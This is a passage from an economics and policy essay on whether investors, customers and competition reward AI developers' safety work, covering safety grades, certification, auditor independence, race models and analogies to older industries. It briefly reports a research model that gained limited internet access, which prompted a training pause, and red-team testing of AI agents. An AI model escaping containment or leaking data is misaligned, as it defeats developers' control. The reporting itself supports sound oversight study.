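| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | D | B− |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D− | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D− |
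| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D− |

The index separates the leaders from the companies at the bottom fairly clearly, but it is much less useful for choosing between the leaders. Anthropic has a better overall grade than OpenAI, but both have the same letter grade for existential safety, which concerns the largest disasters. An investor worried mainly about such disasters would have little reason to pay more for Anthropic.

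The reviewers relied on public material and a voluntary company survey. They had no access like METR's, so a careful developer that publishes little may look worse than it is. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model behaves in use. The reviewers did, however, judge the substance of companies' commitments as well as their documentation. They criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause, and called this "moving goalposts".

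The institute hopes that low grades will embarrass companies into improving. Evidence that the grades affect financing is hard to find. xAI got a D in the previous edition, from winter 2025, but investors still bought shares in its parent company, SpaceX, in June.

### Certificates for companies and agents

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including policies, clear responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews. A company seeking certification pays an outside certification body, whose auditors examine its records and interview staff to check whether it follows its own procedures. Business customers can ask for the certificate when they review a vendor's security.

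Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have certificates for some of their AI services. The standard sets no maximum level of risk, so a company can assess risks methodically and still accept large ones. A customer may therefore learn from the certificate that a vendor is organised, but not whether its models are safe.

A newer certificate, AIUC-1, is based more directly on tests of the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, launched it in 2025 for AI agents. The vendor pays, auditors check its safeguards, and testers try to make the agent leak data or take actions it shouldn't. The company also arranges insurance for certified agents, so it is one of the few assessors with a direct financial reason to assess agents accurately, since certifying too many unreliable ones could lead to more claims.

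That is a better incentive than an ordinary auditor has, but it applies only to the losses the insurance covers. AIUC-1 is also mainly for businesses that build agents, often on top of a frontier developer's model. If two vendors earned the certificate using models from different developers, a customer would learn little about which developer takes more care with its most dangerous research.

### Letting someone else choose the auditor

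Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and CNA reports that experts see this as a threat to the reviewers' independence. The evaluator METR takes no fee, but a developer that disliked its findings could invite a more lenient one next time. One remedy is for a third party, such as a regulator or an industry body, to assign the auditor and pay it from a common fund.

The best evidence for this remedy comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe an experiment in which some plants instead got randomly assigned auditors paid from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements to check them. Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was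 higher. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so random assignment may not explain all of the improvement.

A regulator would find it harder to catch a lazy auditor of AI models than a lazy auditor of factory smoke. An inspector can remeasure the smoke from a chimney, but nobody has an equally reliable way to measure whether a model would misbehave in a situation its testers did not think of. Qualified people are scarce too. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares METR's role to that of examiners who work inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole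 teams of examiners, backed by decades of established practice.

A developer might also share less with an auditor it did not choose. Much of what METR learned depended on Anthropic's voluntary cooperation, which included long discussions with two of the company's best-informed researchers. An assigned auditor would probably need a legal right to see documents and interview staff. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House agreement to conduct independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, but developers can more easily promise to have an evaluator than give up control over who it is.

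### Making developers disclose the same things

Economists argue that if developers can prove how safe they are at little cost, eventually only the worst will gain from staying silent. The safest developer discloses first, which makes buyers think less of the rest, so the next safest discloses too, and so on. AI developers have not behaved this way, partly because proof is expensive and can reveal secrets. The argument also assumes that buyers and investors treat silence as a bad sign, and xAI's investors did not obviously do so.

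Tomei and colleagues want standard disclosures so that buyers can compare developers. The disclosures would cover, among other things, how a developer divides its computing power, how it intends its models to behave and how it tests them against attack. Anthropic, for example, has given a figure of 6% for safety's share of its research computing in one week. That figure would be more useful if every developer published one for the whole year, using the same definition.

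The definition would cause arguments, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably helps both safety and sales, and a developer that wanted a better figure could count all of it as safety. Companies would also have a reason to improve whatever the form covers and neglect the rest. Tomei and colleagues also acknowledge a trade-off between disclosure and intellectual property, the same one that led Anthropic to redact METR's assessment. A regulator or auditor could receive the sensitive parts in confidence, but buyers would then have to trust its judgment. AI risk bonds would also depend on this kind of trusted judgment.

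### Penalties for false claims

Legal penalties can turn an easily made claim into a useful signal. In the lemons example, suppose that an audit costs $0.3 million per customer and that a developer that passes can charge $3 million more. A careless developer risks only the fee by applying, so it will apply unless the audit catches more than 90% of careless developers. If a developer that falsely claimed to be careful also had to pay a $9 million penalty when caught, an audit that caught 23% of careless developers would deter it. Penalties are most valuable when auditors miss a lot, as they probably do with AI.

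The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against companies that deceive consumers. According to CBS News, the FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

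An FTC investigation can compel a developer to hand over internal documents, which most investors cannot do. Zvi similarly thinks Congress should obtain the full version of METR's assessment. Opening an investigation does not mean the FTC has found that either company deceived anyone.

Punishing false statements can also lead companies to disclose less. Anthropic's long risk reports give a regulator many statements to check against the company's private documents, while a developer that publishes only a vague commitment to safety provides almost none. Companies may also worry that a government will use such cases against developers it dislikes, especially after the California ruling in the Pentagon dispute. There is no public evidence of that motive in the FTC's investigation, which also covers OpenAI. A law that required every frontier developer to answer the same questions, and punished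 false answers, would at least stop developers from avoiding the penalty by staying silent.

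## When speed is worth more than safety

Even if investors and customers could tell which developer was safer, that developer would benefit only if their reward exceeded what it lost by going slower. Economists study this loss with race models, in which firms gain from finishing first and can speed up by taking less care.

### How a race reduces safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman started this line of research with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams race to build an extremely powerful AI system. Safety work slows a team down, and only the winner's system matters. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that when one team cuts safety to improve its chances, the others have a reason to do the same.

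If the teams know each other's abilities, the leader's safety level is

$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the chance that the leader's system does not cause a disaster, and $\Delta$ is the leader's head start, scaled so that perfect safety would use up a head start of 1. The variable $e$ is how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if losing is as bad as a disaster. With a head start of 0.2, the leader accepts an 80% chance of disaster if $e$ is 1 and a 50% chance if $e$ is 0.4. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake.

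In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that want to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the industry's resources, they put more of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

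A much simpler contest than theirs shows why. Suppose that a firm's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total speed, and that the chance of disaster is the share of resources the winner put into speed. Each firm cares only about winning without a disaster. If a firm in a race of two increases its speed by 1%, its chance of winning rises by about 0.5%. In a race of ten, the same increase raises its chance by about 0.9%, because the firm's speed is a smaller part of the total. The loss of safety is the same in both races. Two firms would therefore each put 33% of their resources into speed, three would put in 40%, and ten would put in 47%.

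In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Suppose that the winner earns $100 billion if all goes well, that every firm counts a disaster as a loss of $300 billion, and that the chance of disaster is 30%. Winning is then worth −$20 billion on average, and letting a competitor win is worth −$90 billion. A firm that expects somebody else to build AGI anyway is $70 billion better off winning, although every firm would be better off if nobody built it. Dziuda gives this explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists behind the model work.

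Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI less likely to be catastrophic below the critical size and more likely above it. Impatience may explain the difference. Firms that expect to gain from AGI want it soon, but if extra resources bring it close anyway, they gain less from hurrying and can spend more on safety. Firms that expect to lose from AGI have a reason to hold back, but holding back achieves less if AGI will arrive soon whatever they do.

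These results assume a large prize for being first, a disaster that hurts every firm, and safety work that takes resources away from speed. The assumption about safety work fits research on preventing catastrophes better than work on everyday reliability, which customers pay for. The large prize for being first is also uncertain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all earn large revenues at the same time, so finishing second is still valuable. Nobody knows whether today's industry is above or below the critical size, because that depends on the value of AGI and the chance of disaster.

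### When competitors hold back

A shared danger can also make competitors cautious. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, which is slower than the firms' top speed. If either firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

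Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10% a year if they race and by 5% if they slow down to keep pace with safety. Slowing down is then more profitable for both only if racing carries a risk of disaster above about 5% a year. If the risk is 3% a year, even a binding agreement to slow down would reduce their profits. The public might still want one, because a disaster would also harm people outside the firms, and the model leaves out those losses.

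When the danger is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, either racing or pacing can last, since each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. When the danger is high enough, only pacing can last. Faster safety research and more patient owners both favour pacing.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a model, it can build a larger lead before its competitor responds. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could therefore help developers trust each other, as well as inform investors.

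Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that competition can even make firms wait longer than would maximize their joint profits. In their model, two firms decide when to release a product that may be unsafe. If the first to release gets a lasting advantage, both may release too early. But if their own tests are poor, each may prefer to let the other go first and see what happens. Waiting to learn from the other firm's release works only for dangers that show up after release and stop when the firm withdraws the product.

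### Cheaper computing for the more careful firm

Frontier developers spend most of their capital on computing power, so cheaper capital is in effect a discount on computing. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied whether such a discount makes a race safer. Each firm in their model buys computing power and divides it between performance, $p$, and safety, $s$:

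$$p = B X_p^{\beta} \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}$$

$X_s$ and $X_p$ are the amounts of computing a firm puts into safety and performance. $A$ and $B$ measure how productive the firm is at safety and performance, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how quickly each improves with more computing. $\theta$ sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. $s$ is the odds against the firm causing a disaster, so an $s$ of 9 means a 10% chance of one. A firm's chance of winning is its share of total performance.

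Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5 and a firm with an $s$ of 9 doubles its spending on both performance and safety. If $\theta$ is 0.5, its chance of causing a disaster falls from 10% to 8.5%. If $\theta$ is 1.5, the chance rises to 11.7%, because the more powerful system is much harder to make safe. To stay at 10%, the firm would have to multiply its safety spending by 2.8 instead of doubling it. Jensen and colleagues find that when identical firms all get cheaper computing, the outcome becomes more dangerous if $\theta$ is greater than $\alpha/\beta$ and safer if $\theta$ is smaller.

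A discount for one firm also changes how its competitor behaves. The firm with the discount can spend more on safety, but it can also compete harder, and a competitor that falls behind may cut corners to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found this tendency among participants who were paired anonymously as companies in a technological race and could develop their technology safely or unsafely over an average of ten rounds. A short game is weak evidence about how a real company would behave, but it supports the assumption that falling behind creates pressure to cut corners.

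Jensen and colleagues find that giving one firm a very large discount on computing can make a disaster extremely unlikely. The competitor can no longer keep up, so the favoured firm can stop chasing performance and concentrate on safety. Smaller discounts can make a disaster more likely. In several of their comparisons, one firm pays half as much for computing as the other, but investors are unlikely to offer anything close to that. If a chip lasts five years and capital costs 10%, reducing the cost of capital by half a percentage point makes the chip only about 1.3% cheaper to own.

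Who should get a discount also depends on the firms' productivity. If safety becomes much harder as performance rises, a discount does more good at the firm that is better at producing performance, because a larger lead reduces some of the pressure on it. If $\theta$ is very high, giving neither firm a discount is safest. If safety is fairly easy to maintain and either firm could cause a disaster, the weaker firm should get the discount to keep it from falling further behind.

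The answer also depends on why one firm is more careful than the other. In the main version, the careful firm believes safety is harder to achieve than its competitor does. In an appendix, the careful firm instead expects to lose more in a disaster. The blogger quevivasbien explored this second version with the same model in *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*.

| Why one firm is more careful | Where a discount does more for safety |
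|---|---|
| It thinks safety is much harder than its competitor does | At the careful firm, if only the winner can cause a disaster |
| It thinks safety is somewhat harder | Often at the competitor |
| It would lose more in a disaster | Usually at the competitor |
| It would lose more and is better at producing performance | At the careful firm for a middle range of $\theta$, otherwise at the competitor |

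The third row is surprising. According to quevivasbien, a firm with a lot to lose probably protects its safety spending even when computing is expensive, while a less careful firm cuts it, so cheaper computing changes safety more at the less careful firm. In the fourth row, a wider gap in how much the firms would lose shrinks the range in which the careful firm should get the discount.

This complicates the argument that markets reward caution, because lawsuits, insurance premiums and lost customers make a developer careful by giving it more to lose. In the same model, raising one firm's potential losses makes both firms safer, since its competitor is under less pressure to race. So the threat of losses improves safety, but rewarding the firm with cheaper capital may not.

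### What a month's delay costs

If investors accepted an annual return half a percentage point lower on the $81.3 billion raised in Anthropic's listing, the difference would be worth about $0.4 billion a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October 2026. If it kept growing at that rate and a delay left the company a month behind for a whole year, Anthropic would lose about $10 billion in revenue, 25 times the saving from the lower return. Delaying only October's growth by a month would cost about $0.8 billion, still twice the saving.

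Zvi gives Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter as 11%, so $10 billion in revenue would bring in $1.1 billion in profit. Losing that revenue could reduce profit by several times that amount, because Anthropic has to pay for much of its computing whether it uses it or not. A delay in training might cost less than a month of growth, because customers can keep buying the existing models. Safety work done during the delay might prevent an accident or a government order to take a model offline, and it might protect people whose losses would not appear in Anthropic's accounts.

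The comparison also counts the saving only on new money, although a lower cost of capital raises the value of existing shares too. The formula that Hartzmark and Shue used to value projects gives an estimate of this increase. Suppose Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion, with a cost of capital of 10% and cash flows that grow by 5% a year. Reducing the cost of capital to 9.5% would add $167 billion to its value. Delaying all its future cash flows by a month would subtract only about $12 billion. On these assumptions, investors could offset the delay by lowering the cost of capital by 4 basis points.

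It is uncertain whether they would do so. Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate for ethical investors, 0.44 basis points, would be far too small. The 18 to 24 basis points in one of Cheng and colleagues' scenarios would be more than enough. But if Anthropic permanently lost customers to competitors during the month, and with them 5% of its future profits, it would need about 29 basis points. The greatest cost of a delay may therefore be the loss of market position rather than the wait itself.

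Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a similar conclusion. In Gan's main scenario, three developers race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They hurry partly because they prefer money sooner and because each controls only part of the danger. If those were their only reasons, they would delay another month for one-eleventh of the safety that the delay would bring. Gan attributes the rest of their haste to the contest for commercial leadership.

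Gan assumed how fast the developers race and then worked out how strong the contest must be to explain that speed. The scenario is therefore not independent evidence that real developers feel this much pressure.

### Why developers ask for common limits

A rule that slowed every developer equally would not change their relative positions. In Gan's scenario, racing developers finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximizes their joint profits, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If only one developer adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less of the benefit. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also reports results for a 25% chance. These figures illustrate how the incentives work and are not forecasts.

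Anthropic described the same bind to its investors. By Zvi's reading of the prospectus, the company will let in outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but the rest of its proposal for slowing down has to apply to the whole industry. Its business plan relies on using AI to build better AI ("closing the loop"), and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. The administration was reluctant, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Treasury's reply: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

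Developers may want common limits both out of concern for the public and to avoid an expensive race. Bueno de Mesquita makes this point about calls for regulation in general. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who worry that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

The White House got Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia to sign an accord on September 29. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan therefore expects it to do nothing to slow the race, though the audits could reduce risk if they led to more safety work.

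On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the limits could rise over time, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

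Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so lower scores are better. Pachocki had proposed the measure eight days earlier. He expected AI to help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, perhaps faster than monitoring could improve, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

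A limit on perplexity could push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text. Developers might then race just as hard using a method the limit did not cover. Altman and Brockman proposed using other tests alongside perplexity, which could detect some of these gains in capability.

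### Delays that developers accepted alone

OpenAI has nevertheless slowed down several times without a common rule. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, according to Altman, the Hugging Face break-in in July forced the company to pause its training. On August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. It then stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the "real competitive cost" of the September pause as a reason for common standards.

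These pauses are evidence against the simplest race models, in which no developer would stop while its rivals continued. But the July and September pauses followed failures of OpenAI's own containment, and another failure could have done the company great harm, so it had a selfish reason to stop as well as a public-spirited one. The August and September pauses also lasted less than four weeks in total, and OpenAI has not said how much business it lost because of them. In September Pachocki said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers agreed on shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026).

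Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model is stronger evidence, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. The Associated Press reported that he called six weeks "substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic may also have been protecting its reputation. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company faced growing criticism from people in AI safety who had once been its closest allies.

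Anthropic also announced that it would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. Amodei, its chief executive, recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, and *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to require it. Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one he wants for everyone, though he said the company may lengthen its own wait over time.

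## Whether safer practices spread to competitors

The public is exposed to the risk from every developer, so a market that rewards one careful company does little good if the others carry on as before. The race models show that they might even become less careful. For the argument to work, a safer practice has to reach competitors, and a market can bring that about in three ways:

| Route | What happens | Evidence it would leave |
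|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Competitors see that a practice succeeds and copy it | They adopt it soon after the pioneer gains from it, although nobody requires it |
| Buyers' demands | Large customers require it from all their suppliers | It appears in contracts, and those customers' suppliers adopt it before other firms do |
| Selection | Careless firms lose customers or funding and shrink | Market shares shift, even if no firm changes what it does |

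Competition that favors safer developers can make an industry safer on average while total harm grows. Suppose a careful developer causes one accident per million tasks, a careless developer causes five, and each handles half of a market of 10 million tasks. Together they cause 30 accidents. If the careful developer's share rises to 80%, the total falls to 18. But if the market also doubles, the total is 36.

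A law or an international agreement can also make a whole industry adopt a practice at once. Crediting the market therefore requires evidence that firms adopted the practice before governments made them, or that firms facing more market pressure adopted it more fully. Researchers have looked for such evidence in older industries, where the data are much better than for AI.

### Green buildings in California

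In the 2000s some Californian cities began to require green design in their own new buildings. Most of the rules specified LEED, a private standard that awards points for measures ranging from installing bike racks to cleaning up polluted land. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) studied whether private developers, who could ignore the rules, adopted LEED anyway.

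Simcoe and Toffel collected data on 735 cities from 2001 to 2008. Cities with a green building rule were larger, richer and greener than the rest, so they compared 26 of these cities with 180 others that had similar populations and a similar share of Toyota Priuses among their cars, a rough sign of how much residents cared about the environment.

In cities with a rule, private developers registered about 2.1 more buildings a year for LEED certification, which Simcoe and Toffel put at a 30% increase. Registrations were also 12% higher in 80 neighbouring cities without a rule than in similar cities elsewhere. A city can favour green projects when it issues building permits, but only within its own borders, so its permit decisions can't explain the higher registrations in neighbouring cities. The evidence is weaker when each city is compared with its own past. Registrations then rose in both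 groups, but only the rise among neighbours was statistically significant.

Property developers who want a green building need architects and contractors who know the standard, but those professionals have little reason to learn it until developers ask for it. The rules seem to have solved this problem by creating guaranteed work for them on public buildings. Cities with a rule gained about nine more accredited professionals a year than similar cities without one. Greener cities did not respond more strongly, which suggests that the rules did not work mainly by raising awareness.

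Government purchasing rules could help AI testing in the same way. If agencies required independent tests, more people would learn to run them, and a bank could then hire those people. But Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their result where the government is a small buyer or adopters gain little. Public bodies account for about 26% of US spending on building maintenance and repair, whereas the Pentagon agreement was worth less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue. Green certification can also pay for itself, since it adds about $30,000 in design and paperwork to a typical project and certified buildings earn 3% to 5% more in rent. Nobody has found that customers pay a similar premium for a model that is harder to turn into a weapon.

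### A standard that followed trade

ISO 14001 is an environmental counterpart of the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. It covers how a company manages its effects on the environment but sets no limit on pollution. By the end of 2009, more than 220,000 sites in over 150 countries were certified to it.

Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, studied 108 countries over seven years and found that trade encouraged companies to adopt ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, if their country's main export markets had already adopted it. Critics of globalisation had expected trade to lower environmental standards, as countries competed to produce more cheaply. The effect depended on where the exports went, which is what we would expect if buyers were demanding the standard.

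Later research broadly supports this. Liston-Heyes and Heyes, in *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?*, reviewed 20 years of studies and found substantial publication bias, meaning that studies which found an effect were more likely to be published. Exporting still had an effect after they corrected for this bias. The effect seems to depend on the customers, though, because only exports to countries with high incomes or education levels spread the standard.

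A certificate can spread faster than the behaviour it is meant to encourage. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash), a study of about 3,700 American facilities, found that joining ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, improved compliance with government regulations. But *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (Potoski and Prakash 2014) compared countries and found that the standard's effect on pollution depended on how strict each country's own regulations were. So a customer who asked suppliers in different countries for the same certificate would not have got the same reduction in pollution from each.

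### The chemical industry's promise to improve

AI safety frameworks have more in common with Responsible Care, a set of rules that American chemical companies wrote for themselves. Their trade association created it in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. During the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so one company's mistakes damaged the reputation of even the careful ones.

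Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which included more than 100 management practices. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but each decided by how much. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress, and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. They used a government register of toxic releases to study 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was and compared each plant with others of its size in the same industry.

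Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme. In one analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. In a second, which allowed for lasting differences between firms, membership had no statistically significant effect. The industry as a whole cleaned up faster after 1990, but members improved no faster than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. Members could benefit from the programme's good reputation without doing much to earn it, which economists call free-riding.

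Firms in studies like this choose whether to join the programme. If a company joins because it has a pollution problem that is hard to fix, its slow progress afterwards may not be the programme's fault. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger raise this objection to King and Lenox in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft of their own study. They also point out that few plants changed their membership status and that some of the production data was poor. For example, a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

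They solved this by looking at a company's other plants. If local pressure forces a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company. That pressure doesn't directly affect the company's plant in Louisiana, so a change there is more likely to come from membership. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), applied such methods to 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants released 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership offset roughly four years of that decline.

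The two pairs of researchers therefore agree that the programme did not reduce pollution and differ mainly over whether it increased it. The pollution results differ more from the results for accidents than from each other. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, found that membership prevented about three serious accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

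That figure is less certain than it looks. Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, and the benefit appears only after adjusting for which firms chose to join. Another method gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast to companies' financial incentives. Preventing an accident saves the company money on liability and insurance, and managers can prevent many accidents just by being more careful. Cutting pollution often requires expensive equipment, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Companies under the same set of rules seem to have made the changes that were profitable and neglected the rest. If AI developers behave the same way, voluntary frameworks will do more to prevent accidents that hurt the developer than harm to outsiders.

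From 2005 the association required members to get certified by a third party. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents either.

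In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that effective programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. The American nuclear industry faced this threat. Its association twice gave the government regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Competitors find it harder to punish each other directly, because antitrust law restricts the penalties they can agree on. The same law could make it risky for AI developers to enforce a common safety rule without government help.

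### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic wanted its 2023 policy to be "exportable". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) explains that this involves trying out a practice and working to make it cheap enough for a company that has to compete. Anthropic hopes that other developers will then adopt the practice and that governments will see it as practical enough to require.

Frameworks did spread, but usually when governments were asking for them:

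| Date | Who published a framework | What governments were doing |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Britain was preparing for its AI summit and asking developers about their safety policies |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | The British summit had taken place the month before |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | The Seoul summit opened days later |
| February 2025 | Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, with a draft from xAI | The deadline set in Seoul arrived |

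Imitation best explains OpenAI's framework, which appeared three months after Anthropic's without any law or agreement requiring it. But Anthropic was not the only source of the idea, since the evaluator METR, then called ARC Evals, was also promoting such policies at the time. Anthropic describes itself as the first to adopt one.

Governments had more influence on the later frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Meta published its framework in the month of the deadline, 17 months after Anthropic, a delay that critics of the race to the top cite as a failure. Four large companies published within about a week of each other, which would have been unlikely if competition had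 been the main cause.

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, when most of this work was still voluntary. Laws have since made some of it compulsory. GovAI notes that the frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it.

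Anthropic's example may therefore have mattered most as something for governments to copy. That still counts in favour of a developer that goes first, but it is different from investors and customers forcing competitors to follow. There is no public sign that a major customer or investor made a framework a condition of doing business.

There is clearer evidence of buyers' influence in how developers detect misuse. After businesses objected to Anthropic's data-retention rule, both OpenAI and Anthropic designed ways to detect misuse without keeping customers' records. It is most plausible that competitors will copy a safety method when it also improves the product. Anthropic says that other developers now widely use methods it published, such as Constitutional AI, which trains a model to judge its own answers against written principles.

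There is the least evidence that safer practices spread through selection, in which careless developers lose capital and contracts to careful ones. xAI was still able to raise money during a scandal, and no frontier developer has clearly shrunk because it was careless.

### What changes after a framework is published

A framework matters when a developer's tests show that a model may be dangerous. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. At Anthropic, these safeguards include automatic filters that check conversations live, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and stronger protection against theft of the model. Most customers would never have asked for the filters, so this is good evidence that some frameworks have changed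 what developers do as well as what they write.

Other cases are less encouraging. xAI and Mistral both signed the Seoul commitments, and xAI wrote a framework, but the AI Safety Index gave both companies an F for existential safety.

SB 53 penalises a developer that breaks its own framework. But each developer writes its own and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. As with penalties for false claims, the developer that promises the most takes on the most legal risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than seven minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its October rate.

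Outsiders would also struggle to detect free-riding in AI. King and Lenox could detect it among chemical companies because plants above a certain size had to report their toxic releases whether or not they belonged to the programme. SB 53 requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the public summaries, due from 2027, will combine all developers' reports without naming any developer. The summaries may show whether the industry is improving, but not whether the companies with the best frameworks are improving.

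### How commitments weaken

Competitors can also lead a careful developer to lower its standards. Anthropic had always warned in its policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not hold to similar ones, and it revised them in the third version on February 24, 2026.

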